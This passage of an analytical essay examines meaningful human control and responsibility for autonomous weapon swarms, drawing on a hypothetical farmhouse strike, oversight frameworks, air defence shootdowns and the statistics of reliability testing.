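| Requirement links | Connections from each requirement to design, code, test and result | "Release needs four confirmations" leads to the release program and to test 212, which it passed |
| Design rationale | Reasons for a choice, and the alternatives | A memo on why four confirmations and not three |
| Data and model versions | The images, settings and random starting values behind each trained model | Model 7, trained on image set 12 |
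| Change history | Who changed what, when, and who approved it | Confirmation threshold lowered from 0.97 to 0.93 |
| Mission logs | What each drone sensed, received, decided and did | Twelve files, one from each drone |

Engineers can follow the links forward from the requirements to find any that nobody has tested, or back from the code to find features that no requirement calls for. Tracing back from the code might have alerted the planners of the Navy missile test that the software would substitute a better-placed missile.

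A record like this supports the explicit links between machine actions and human decisions that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to create, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the system. A large contractor can have ten thousand correctly linked requirements and no employee who knows how the swarm behaves as a whole. An engineer in a small workshop who completely understands a simple drone and accepts responsibility for it would satisfy the tracing condition without writing anything down, though an investigator would struggle to confirm it.

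### One strike, traced backwards

Suppose at 14:47 one of the twelve drones drops a munition on the farmhouse with the hot tin roof, killing the people inside. Investigators work backwards from the logs, which show that drones 3, 5, 7 and 9 scored the roof 0.98, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96 for "tank" before drone 7 fired.

| Question | What they find | Where the chain ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did drone 7 fire? | Four drones had scored the roof above 0.93 | A rule that worked as written |
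| Why did the rule require four drones? | An engineer's memo multiplied four error rates together, as if the errors were independent | A person |
| Why was the threshold 0.93? | A change board of eight people lowered it after the swarm missed targets in an exercise | A committee |
| Why did a roof score so highly? | Model 7 had learned from images that included no metal roofs | A training run |
| Why were so many drones there? | Each had answered a request for a second look | No decision |

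The memo put the chance of all four drones making the same mistake at 0.5%. The arithmetic was correct, but it wrongly assumed that the drones would make mistakes independently, when they had identical cameras and software. Perhaps another team chose the cameras after the engineer wrote the memo. If so, the investigators would have to ask who should have told whom.

When the change board lowered the threshold from 0.97 to 0.93, it also implicitly reduced the weight given to a wrongful attack, from about 32 times the value of destroying a tank to about 13 times. The minutes might record that the board voted to miss fewer targets, but not whether any member considered civilians.

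When the trace ends at a training run, engineers who have kept the images, settings and random starting values can repeat the run and get much the same model. But none of the model's millions of internal numbers corresponds to a decision about roofs. Investigators can still ask why the images included no metal roofs, and follow that question back to the person who collected them in a region where houses have tiled roofs and the person who accepted them as a fair sample of farmland.

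Investigators can also replay the logs with only the threshold changed, back to 0.97. In that replay, only drone 3 confirms the target, so drone 7 does not fire at 14:47. This makes the board's decision a necessary cause of that strike, but the farmhouse might still have been hit later that afternoon, because the other drones might have flown closer and scored the roof higher. The logs don't contain the images those drones would have taken, so investigators have to rely on simulation for what would have happened after that point.

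Replaying a swarm's behaviour also requires logs with synchronised timestamps. A cheap clock that drifts by three seconds a day can be wrong by a quarter of a second after a two-hour mission, while radio messages may arrive a few thousandths of a second apart. Investigators may then be unable to tell which drone's report set off the others. If a crash destroyed one drone's log, they may never be able to establish this.

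### When no decision matches the behaviour

The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with because every link in the record begins with something a person wrote down, and nobody wrote anything down about the crowd.

Engineers could try to record how rules interact as well as what each rule is for. But 20 rules form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and reviewers would have to consider each of these for different numbers of drones. Even then, they might not foresee the drones crowding at the farmhouse, which also depended on identical cameras and a hot roof. The same problem arose without a swarm when a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado. Investigators could explain each fault but could not trace the combination to anyone's decision.

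One answer is that responsibility falls on whoever chose to combine the parts, knowing they might behave unpredictably together. A drunk driver is likewise responsible for a crash without having foreseen that particular crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also mention a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot blame the coin, because they knowingly relied on a random method. An officer who fields a swarm after reading that its group behaviour is partly unpredictable has made a similar choice.

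But the officer may have no idea what kinds of harm the swarm could cause, whereas everyone knows the two ways a coin can land and roughly what drunk drivers do. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, holds that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen. Liu and Xu make responsibility depend on whether people actually achieved meaningful control. A signature under the words "remaining risk accepted" is decent evidence that the officer expects to answer for the result, which is the second part of the tracing condition, but very poor evidence that the officer understands what the swarm could do, which is the first part.

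The farmhouse incident falls somewhere between these cases. Nobody predicted a false detection at that particular roof, but a competent hazard analysis could find the general problem of drones gathering around a false detection. An officer who never asked whether anyone had looked for this problem deserves some blame. The officer would deserve much less if a thorough search had missed it.

Accountability is different from blame. In *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen (2024) describes accountability as being able and willing to provide information and explanations about one's past actions to a forum that can demand them. Whoever approves the combination should have to explain the decision to field it, how hard engineers searched for bad interactions, and why the operating limits were wide enough to include a farmhouse. Blame for a particular strike should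 depend on what that search could reasonably have found. An army needs to name the approver in advance, because after an accident each office can truthfully say that its own part worked.

### Oversight before, during and after a mission

Verdiesen, whose doctoral research the Royal Netherlands Army supported, argues that meaningful human control is not enough to minimise the unintended consequences of autonomous weapons. Different disciplines define control differently, and the usual military meaning includes the power to prevent an outcome, which people may no longer have after launch. She therefore proposes a framework for human oversight, with three layers and three phases, that includes the institutions that check on the people in charge.

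| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Institutions settle who must account to whom | No process found | A review can demand explanations and impose sanctions |
| Sociotechnical (people working with the machine) | Operators set suitable limits and know what the system can do | Operators understand and supervise it | Operators examine its behaviour and account for it |
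| Technical | The system receives the right goals | The system compares its output with those goals | Engineers can retrieve and understand what it did |

The most important cell has no process in it, because Verdiesen found no mechanism for an independent body to monitor how people supervise a weapon while they are using it. Institutions set rules before a mission and can ask questions afterwards, but reviewers of the farmhouse strike would depend heavily on what the unit under review chose to tell them.

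The framework also identifies three reasons why an explanation may never come. Information about the machine's decisions may be impossible to retrieve. If it is available, operators may lack the skill to interpret it. Even skilled operators may stay silent if no institution presses them to explain. Better mission logs would therefore do little good in an army that does not train its operators or hold inquiries.

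To close the gaps, Verdiesen translates abstract values into measures that observers can check, and she simulated a process with mission planning before a flight and an evaluation after it. A simulation can show that this process is workable, but not that a unit under fire would follow it. Live monitoring by outsiders would be even harder, since commanders will resist sharing operations in progress and the swarm may be out of radio contact. An easier substitute would be to record the operators' screens and commands in a log that the unit cannot edit and must give to independent reviewers. This would not stop a bad strike, but reviewers would no longer have to rely on the unit's own account.

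### Mapping the people in the chain

A traceability record starts from requirements, but designers can also start from people. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) sets out a method for doing this with any autonomous system. Designers draw a diagram of everyone who influences the system, from the user through the manufacturer and trainers to regulators and society. They then follow the chain of control from each person or organisation to the machine, ask what influence each actually has, and check whether each has the knowledge and ability to use that influence. If someone does not, designers can add training, certification or a backup.

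For the armed swarm, the diagram would include the camera supplier, the people who chose the training images and the board that lowered the threshold. Some of them could easily be missing from the requirement links, so investigators could use the diagram as a list of people to interview. It would be even more useful before launch, when the camera supplier could still tell whoever wrote the memo that all twelve cameras were identical.

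Calvert also distinguishes deliberate updates, such as new software or a training course, from the gradual changes that occur as users gain experience and AI learns from past events. The framework treats both as ways to improve control, but they have very different effects on tracing. When a swarm adjusts itself in the field, the change has no author or date, as a software update would, and people who understood the swarm may not understand it months later. An army could prohibit learning during missions, or at least save a copy of the model after every flight.

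Calvert describes an approach from automated driving that quantifies tracing by scoring how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Averaging such scores across people can mislead, because the tracing condition requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility. In an invented example, a programmer scores 0.9 for understanding and 0.2 for accepting responsibility, while a commander scores 0.3 and 0.9. The averages of 0.6 for understanding and 0.55 for responsibility look adequate, but neither person comes close to meeting both parts of the condition.

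Calvert illustrates the method with medical diagnosis and offers it as guidance for others to adapt. Adapting it to weapons would take much work because the diagram leaves out an enemy who is also trying to influence the system.

### Decisions recorded in advance

Devitt proposes that commanders write an advance control directive, in which they state in advance what they want an autonomous system to do when it is out of human reach. People cannot follow each decision of a swarm that acts faster than they can think, and they cannot stay alert while an undersea drone does almost nothing for hours, but they can think carefully beforehand and write down what they decide. Devitt models the directive on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to choose.

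Before signing, the commander works through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulations slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones so that a person can follow the decisions. The directive then sets out the system's capabilities, the missions and conditions the commander authorises, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and what the system must record. It also separates functions that the manufacturer designed from behaviour that the commander authorised, which would help the farmhouse investigators trace responsibility. A more senior commander would generally have to understand the directives of everyone below them and accept ultimate responsibility for deployment.

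Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Plenty of evidence suggests that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition, and war is no more orderly. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine, and that a machine will not change its mind about the directive. This is convincing for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, one of Devitt's less controversial examples, but less so for a swarm, where every drone can follow its instructions while the group does something the directive does not cover. Devitt concedes that such a directive may not fully explain emergent behaviour.

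In judging a commander's responsibility, the quality of the information they received matters as much as their signature. Devitt argues that a commander who receives only part of the facts, selected to suit someone's agenda, has not decided freely enough to be morally responsible. By that standard, the commander at the farmhouse could dispute responsibility if nobody had explained that the engineer's 0.5% figure assumed independent errors.

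A later paper with the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), also proposes replacing talk of control with talk of command. It argues that there is something paradoxical in fielding autonomous systems and then limiting their capacity in order to meet requirements for human control. But limits often make a system simple enough for the person signing the directive to understand, so removing them would weaken command as well.

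Another approach is to make the machine's decision rules readable. *Autonomous Systems*, a volume Williams and Scharre edited for NATO, includes a chapter by Tom Keeley on auditing and tracing a system's internal algorithms for testing and accountability. Keeley has a commercial interest in the idea because he heads a company and invented a technology in this field. If the rule for releasing munitions is explicit, an auditor can enter the logged values, recalculate the decision and find which value was decisive.

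At the farmhouse, this audit would take minutes and end at four scores from a learned classifier. It would be accurate, but it would not explain the roof or the crowd. Even so, an army that keeps the release rule readable and uses learning only in the camera software has fewer places where the chain can end in a training run.

### Many hands

Thousands of people contribute to a weapon, so the search for a responsible person may only produce a scapegoat. Devitt uses the term "cooked" apples for sane, well-meaning soldiers who take the blame for a decision even though their diminished role in it left them without real awareness or control.

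The tracing condition requires at least one responsible person, but there can be more. Sharing responsibility doesn't make anyone less responsible, so each of the eight members of the change board owes a full explanation. Recording individual votes and objections would make this harder to forget, and so would giving one engineer the job of understanding how the parts interact. If the swarm is too complicated for anyone to do that job, the army has a good reason to build a simpler one.

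Appointing one responsible person will not be enough to make a system's behaviour traceable. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) finds no single solution and compares the task with safety research, which has produced training programmes, safety officers, technical standards and studies of how organisations treat risk.

### Secret records

A supplier may own the training images and treat the model as a trade secret, and the army may classify the mission logs. Investigators would then have the scores from the farmhouse but no way to find out why model 7 produced them.

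Much of this tracing depends on contracts. An army can refuse to buy a weapon unless the supplier promises investigators access to the images, the model and the change history. The supplier can also deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the whole file. The code doesn't reveal how the model works, but if the drones log the same code in flight, investigators can confirm that the model they receive is the one that flew. A supplier who refuses all access makes it unduly difficult for users to check the system, contrary to the duty that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place on designers.

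These arrangements would satisfy an army's own investigators more than anyone else. The relatives of the people in the farmhouse would still have to trust an inquiry whose evidence they could not examine.

### Understanding on paper

A commander can sign a statement of understanding without understanding the system. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) lists ignorance of the system among the threats to control, whether from poor training or an incomplete grasp of how the weapon makes decisions.

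Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general must consider before using an autonomous weapon. The general must compare its range, accuracy and explosive power with those of weapons that people operate, and judge whether it can comply with the law in that particular place. The general must also consider whether the mission needs closer supervision than usual, whether the enemy might tamper with the software, and whether the operators might lack training. Somebody must be able to switch the weapon off at once. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will assess all this properly just because a procedure requires it.

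Armies can directly test whether commanders understand how a swarm will behave. An examiner might show a commander 20 simulated scenes and ask what the swarm will do in each. If the swarm fires in half of them, a commander who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. Devitt similarly suggests testing commanders' probabilistic reasoning and their skills in specific scenarios.

The designers should take the same test, with more drones, failing radio links and buildings new to the classifier. If they cannot predict what the swarm will do either, probably nobody meets the first part of the tracing condition, and the army will know this while it can still decide not to deploy the swarm.

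## Combining design control with military planning

Engineers usually finish a weapon years before anyone plans the mission that uses it, and they may never meet the planners. Steven Umbrello argued in 2021 that each group controls part of what an autonomous weapon does, and that together they can control enough of it. He took his account of planning from Merel Ekelhof, who studied how armed forces choose and attack targets.

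### What planners settle before take-off

In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Ekelhof follows a pilot through a routine air strike. Her research included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In her example, an F-16 carries satellite-guided bombs to a military compound at night in thick cloud and heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, a recommended mix of weapons, the exact point to hit and a weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The flight then has six steps.

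| Step | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Find | The pilot flies to the weapon's envelope, the area within which the bomb can effectively reach its target |
| Fix | The pilot cannot see the compound, so relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier approval to identify it |
| Track | The compound does not move, so the pilot only has to keep flying |
| Target | Others have already dealt with the law and the risk to civilians, and the pilot may have permission to strike without asking again |
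| Engage | A computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself |
| Assess | The pilot may be able to report only that the bomb hit, and others gather evidence of the damage later |

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. Ekelhof therefore thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has meaningful control, rather than whether the military organisation does. She calls this distributed control, because many people make the important decisions at different times. Her later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* makes a similar point using an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. In this example, the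 public asks about the operator, but designers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that area also had control to exercise.

### Umbrello's argument

Umbrello joins this account of planning to the tracking and tracing conditions. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Soldiers and weapons act within plans that settle targets, places, munitions and acceptable harm in advance.
2. Even a weapon that selects its own targets is therefore never "fully" autonomous in the sense of setting its own purposes.
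3. A plan cannot make a weapon follow it, so engineers must design the weapon to respond to the planners' reasons, and somebody must understand the weapon and answer for it.
4. Planners can choose a weapon sensibly only if they know how it behaves, and designers can build in the planners' aims and legal limits only if they know what those are.
5. Systems engineering can treat the weapon, its designers and its planners as one system and model its complexity.

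Umbrello concludes that engineers can design for complexity and define the limits of emergent behaviour more clearly, so "full" autonomy is not itself the problem. He argues that more autonomy could in some cases increase human control, but says he is not advocating fully autonomous weapons.

His most practical proposal is to have the experts who plan operations join the design teams. This is good advice whether or not the rest of his argument is correct. In the farmhouse case, a planner who knew that local barns had tin roofs could have told the people choosing the training images.

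The second premise is true but proves little. Schraagen (2024), in *Bounded Autonomy*, likewise holds that systems have only bounded autonomy, just as people have bounded rationality. But most critics of autonomous weapons fear that a drone will attack the wrong house, not that it will invent its own war aims. A drone can make that mistake while serving the commander's purposes as well as its software allows.

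### From a chosen target to a chosen area

Planning gives people the most control in cases like the F-16 example, where they chose the target. An autonomous weapon selects targets after activation, so planners can approve an area and a type of target but usually not the particular object. Umbrello suggests that replacing the F-16 pilot with a machine would be benign, and he is probably right. If the machine flew to the compound and released the bomb at the approved coordinates, all the earlier checks would still apply. But it would not select a target, as the weapons under debate do.

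Umbrello also argues that an autonomous weapon can kill a civilian only if the civilian is inside the weapon's envelope, which planners fix before launch. This stretches Ekelhof's term, which refers to where the aircraft has to be when it releases the bomb. In her account, the people in danger are those near the aim point. If the bomb can kill within 50 metres (an invented figure), the danger area is about 0.008 square kilometres, which analysts can study for days. The valley that the twelve search drones cover is 4 square kilometres, about 500 times as large, and planners would have to vet every barn and car in it for a whole afternoon.

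Limiting where a weapon can cause harm also does not control what it does within that area. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over a large area until it detects an enemy radar and then crashes into it. The Harpy cannot exceed a set time or leave a set area, but it apparently cannot call off its own attack if people come close to the radar.

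In his doctoral dissertation, *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, Umbrello (2021) grants that a weapon operating within a plan may still show "wanton recalcitrance", his phrase for departing from what people intended. Most of the work of controlling its behaviour therefore falls to the designers.

### When separate plans meet

Planners estimate civilian harm for one mission at a time. Suppose two brigades send swarms into neighbouring valleys. Each brigade's planners expect villagers to escape over the mountain pass between the valleys, so they leave the pass out of their search area but let their drones follow enemy vehicles towards it. Each estimate is reasonable on its own, but families from both valleys meet at the pass and block it, and traffic backs up into both search areas.

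Armies coordinate their missions, particularly to keep aircraft apart. But checking whether two flight paths cross is much easier than predicting how two swarms and the people below them will react to each other, and 30 missions in one day form 435 pairs. Umbrello argues for looking at the whole system but gives no procedure for finding which missions might interact in this way.

Even a small interaction can be dangerous. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines how the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's air defence system, Aegis, first labelled the airliner as track 4474. Aegis then automatically changed the label to 4131 to match the one used by a nearby frigate, USS Sides, and 4474 passed to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain, who did not know about the change,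 received a report that the airliner was descending, as an attacker might, when it was climbing.

Two ships that share a radar picture need a common label, or track number, for each aircraft, and reusing old numbers is routine. The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had performed as designed. A mission plan is very unlikely to have mentioned track numbers.

### Whether anyone has shown how to design for complexity

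In his 2021 argument, Umbrello supports his fifth premise with architecture models, simulations, reliability statistics, the psychology of decisions and smarter control algorithms. He does not apply them to a particular weapon or compare predicted with observed behaviour. He reasons that planning and design shape each other, so engineers can model them together and therefore design for the resulting complexity. The last step does not follow, because a model that includes the planners is larger and harder to check than a model of the drones alone, and checking every state of the drones alone is already infeasible for all but very small swarms.

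Umbrello's paper asserts that designers can design for complexity but does not show it. Better evidence comes from hazard analyses and swarm experiments, which sometimes find interactions that nobody had written down. Umbrello gives a good reason to extend such work to planners, but does not estimate how many interactions it would miss.

Umbrello's dissertation adds value sensitive design, a method in which designers identify the values at stake and turn them into technical requirements. He concedes that general aims, such as avoiding disproportionate harm, are harder to design for than immediate commands. But he argues that semi-autonomous weapons already respond to some general aims, citing drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, which can take off, land and navigate without a person flying them. These abilities are a weak basis for expecting a machine to weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

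The dissertation also draws on an article in which Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel warn that machine learning can change a system until it no longer embodies the values its designers built in. They would therefore monitor the system throughout its life and redesign it if necessary. This is sensible, but it means that nobody can settle control once and for all before launch. Umbrello also accepts that Verdiesen's framework for human oversight leaves gaps while a weapon is in use, and hopes that value sensitive design can help fill them.

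Umbrello's 2022 book, *Designed for Death*, takes the same approach and aims to be a realistic but optimistic guide to designing "killer robots" with human values in mind. Few people seem to have replied directly to the two-level argument, so much of the case against it comes from writing about other weapons or other models of control.

### A missing "not"

Umbrello considers what should happen if a weapon kills more civilians than its planners had accepted. Investigators would check its history to see whether its designers had made it as responsive as possible to the intentions of the relevant people. If they had not, then according to the printed text of the 2021 paper, the weapon was under meaningful human control, planners should not have chosen it, and its deployment was unlawful. The last two conclusions make sense only if the weapon was not under such control, so the sentence is almost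 certainly missing a "not".

With the word restored, the passage offers a possible test for a ban. The conclusion is less clear if the designers did everything anyone knew how to do and the swarm still attacked the farmhouse. If good design is enough for control, the swarm was under control even though no one wanted the attack. If control requires the swarm to respond to the reasons for sparing the farmhouse, it was not under control, however carefully people had planned and built it. The second answer fits the tracking condition better, but it means that combining planning with design cannot guarantee control over behaviour that neither planners nor designers foresaw.

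The conclusion of unlawfulness also needs more argument. Under the law of war, an attack's lawfulness depends on the harm the attacker expected, and states have not yet agreed on a binding treaty that requires meaningful human control.

### Targets that nobody chose in advance

Umbrello concedes that his approach works less well when engagements change during the mission. He thinks this will happen most often with ground weapons, which may meet new situations even inside the planned area. Planning may then be insufficient, and he hopes design can compensate. He therefore suggests regulating ground, air and naval weapons separately instead of banning all fully autonomous weapons, though he admits that states could evade very specific categories.

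Whether planners chose the target in advance seems to matter more than whether the weapon flies. The Harpy and the twelve search drones both find their own targets from the air. A ground robot sent to demolish one vetted bridge would be much closer to Ekelhof's F-16. Even human pilots lose much of the benefit of planning when targets appear unexpectedly. According to Ekelhof's ICRC post, the briefing may contain little more than an area and a time, with a few details by radio later. The pilot may attack without knowing the type of target.

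The concession covers a large part of the dispute, because planning gives the most control over a target that people have already chosen, while an autonomous weapon is most useful when people have not yet chosen the target.

### Operators with six seconds

Designers and planners have tried to confine air defence systems for longer than any other weapons. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 of these systems, used by at least 60 states: 11 short-range systems, 11 that protect wider areas and 6 that intercept ballistic missiles. They recorded how automation had grown over time and, where they could, how fast each system responds and how many targets it can handle at once. They then looked closely at five shootdowns: Iran Air 655, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020, and the two Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003.

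In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. Russia's S-400 takes nine or ten seconds and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision. Operators now have less to do, but they have only a few seconds to judge whether a very complicated machine is wrong, so their control has become "meaning-less", the term in Bode and Watts's title.

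The catalogue gives a clearer picture of what the systems can do than of how crews use them. This is because Bode and Watts relied on public sources, including manufacturers' brochures, and the rules on when crews may fire are often secret. They describe their entries as indicative. They studied only incidents that ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often an operator catches a machine's mistake.

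Umbrello could reply that he never relied on the operator, since control belongs to the whole organisation. The Vincennes case partly supports this reply. Aegis had a long-range radar meant to give crews more time to judge, but commanders sent the ship close to an airfield, where the crew had about four minutes between detecting the airliner and deciding to fire. The Navy had also loosened its rules on firing after an Iraqi attack killed 37 sailors on USS Stark the year before. Closer contact between designers and planners might have exposed the mismatch between the radar and the mission.

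But the captain of the Sides, which did not have Aegis, had the same radar data and did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. The safeguard that worked was the captain's judgment at the time. Bode and Watts accordingly treat the interaction between operator and machine as the decisive part of human control, ahead of technical limits and restrictions on use. They would require operators to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. Good planning and design can help operators meet these requirements but cannot remove the need for them.

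Planners can also restore control in a way that prevents the weapon from serving its purpose. After the Patriot shootdowns, crews needed specific permission before firing. Bode and Watts cite John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with long experience of Patriot, who judged that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a check.

### Control that varies with the weapon and its use

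Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, propose a model in which the amount of human control required depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A person must be able to stop mistakes that the machine would miss, must be criminally responsible if an attack turns out to be a war crime, and must make the moral decisions about life and death. Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Umbrello also uses Sharkey's levels, as do Bode and Watts.

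| Level | Division of work | Where the model would allow it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Anywhere |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | Anywhere |
| 3 | Software selects and a person must approve | Planned targets, or places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks unless a person stops it | Defence against objects only |
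| 5 | Software selects and attacks alone | Almost nowhere |

Levels 3 and 4 would be allowed only where states had agreed on an exception for a particular kind of weapon and use. Otherwise, levels 1 and 2 would apply. Umbrello thinks level 5 can be acceptable if planning and design are both good enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider it incompatible with meaningful control unless the area and time are so limited that a person's choice still reliably determines the target.

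Even Ekelhof's planned strike would need somebody to confirm, shortly before the attack, that nothing important had changed at the compound. The armed search drones would face a stricter rule because they attack targets that nobody chose in advance, in a valley with civilians, using learned software and swarm behaviour. A person would have to choose every target, so drones behind a hill and out of radio contact could search but not fire.

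Such caution has some precedent. The UK's Brimstone missile could originally search for its own targets within a box that an operator had drawn. The Royal Air Force judged this mode incompatible with its rules for Afghanistan, and in 2007 it asked for a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

This model handles emergent behaviour better than Umbrello's, because it does not depend on anyone having predicted the behaviour. If all twelve drones circle the farmhouse, the person choosing the targets can still decide against firing. The drones' repeated reports could mislead that person, though Amoroso and Tamburrini ask for training and for displays that explain the machine's choices.

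The exception for defence against objects is the weakest part. It covers much of air defence, where Bode and Watts found that approving an attack and vetoing one can become the same thing at machine speed. It also relies on a person or system correctly identifying the target as an object. Patriot's software classified a British jet carrying two people as a missile, and Iran says its forces mistook the Flight 752 airliner for a cruise missile. A crew that sees a missile on the screen and has six seconds to object cannot easily tell that the target is carrying people and that the stricter rule should apply.

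## What testing and safety arguments can and cannot show

An air defence crew with six seconds to object to a target has to rely mainly on evidence that engineers gathered long before the battle. Much of that evidence comes from trials in which nothing went wrong. A simple formula gives the lowest failure rate that such trials can support, which is often higher than hoped.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose that a weapon wrongly attacks in a fraction $p$ of its encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it gets through $n$ of them without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. To find out how bad the weapon could be despite a clean record, engineers look for the value of $p$ at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

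$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When a weapon passes every trial, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the highest rate that would still give it at least a 5% chance of doing so. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails.

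The armed search drones meet about 24 civilian vehicles on a two-hour mission. To show that the drones wrongly attack fewer than 0.5% of them, testers need 600 encounters without a wrongful attack, or 25 missions. The expected number of wrongful attacks is then at most 0.12 per mission, or 6 over a campaign of 50 missions. Keeping the campaign total to 0.12 requires a rate of 1 in 10,000. Showing a rate that low would take 30,000 encounters without a wrongful attack, or almost three and a half years at one mission a day.

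Test schedules can also break the assumption of independence. Suppose a swarm wrongly attacks 10% of civilian vehicles on 5% of days, perhaps because of unusual light, and makes no mistakes on other days. Its average error rate is 0.5%, so if encounters were independent it would have only a 5% chance of passing a test of 600 encounters, but its real chance depends on how many days the testers spread those encounters over.

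| Days over which testers spread 600 encounters | Chance that the swarm passes |
| --- | --- |
| 600 | 5% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 5 | 77% |

A week at a well-equipped range could therefore produce an impressive number of trials and very little evidence about unusual light.

### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

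Testing may still take too long if developers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this extrapolation with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing bugs had cut one program's failures from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

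An army that can accept one wrongful attack in 10,000 encounters needs far less testing than this. The result is more relevant to functions that must almost never fail, such as the software that prevents a munition from releasing over its own airfield. Butler and Finelli also accept that testers could verify a system that rarely makes decisions if they could test it much faster than real time. A simulator might run 30,000 encounters overnight, but someone still has to determine whether each decision was right, and the simulator may leave out the tin roofs.

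Redundancy does not easily solve this problem either. Butler and Finelli argue that, at the failure rates that matter here, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Four drones with different classifiers would check a target better than four with the same classifier, but engineers could not simply multiply the error rates to get the chance that all four are wrong.

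Later writers on software reliability reached similar conclusions. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood finds that only "relatively modest" claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising the difficulty of demonstrating ultra-high reliability that way.

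### Adding what engineers already know

The usual reply is that engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have proofs about parts of the software or years of experience with a similar system, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with test results. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a swarm has no dangerous flaw in its targeting, and then run 3,000 trials without seeing one. How much more confident they should be depends on how often the flaw, if it exists, would appear in a trial.

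| If the flaw exists, it causes a failure in | Chance of a flaw before testing | Chance after 3,000 clean trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trial in 1,000 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 trial in 10,000 | 10% | 7.6% |
| 1 trial in 100,000 | 10% | 9.7% |

In the middle row, the engineers can claim an average failure rate of about 1 in 130,000 after a tenth of the trials that the 3/n bound requires to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. But their opinion before the tests already implied 1 in 100,000, so the trials contributed very little. A colleague who began only 50% sure that there was no flaw would still see a 43% chance of one after the same trials.

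The method is sound and is useful when the initial confidence rests on strong evidence, such as a proof that a simple monitor works. For emergent behaviour, the initial confidence would be an opinion about interactions that nobody has examined, and a few thousand trials would hardly change it.

### Why swarms use up evidence faster

Emergence changes what testers should count as a trial. If twelve drones fly 100 missions without a failure, engineers studying a fault in single drones have 1,200 trials and can put an upper bound of about 0.25% on the fault rate, at 95% confidence. Engineers studying crowding have only 100 trials, because crowding involves the whole swarm and each mission counts once, so their bound is about 3%. If the commander then sends forty drones, there are no trials at that size, and the Vicsek model gives reason not to assume that the record with twelve still applies.

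One could instead try to calculate a swarm's reliability from that of its parts. Johnson and Butler say in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is feasible only when a model contains few interacting components and their failures affect one another in simple ways. A swarm has many components and depends on their interactions, which also cause the state explosion that limits model checking.

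The bound also assumes that trials represent real use, but an enemy will try to make real use differ from the trials. Suppose that a swarm attacks the wrong object in a fifth of its encounters with decoys and never makes a mistake otherwise. If decoys appear in one test encounter in 2,000, its failure rate in testing averages 1 in 10,000, however many trials are run. An enemy who notices the weakness and puts a decoy in every second encounter raises the rate to 1 in 10 without any change to the software.

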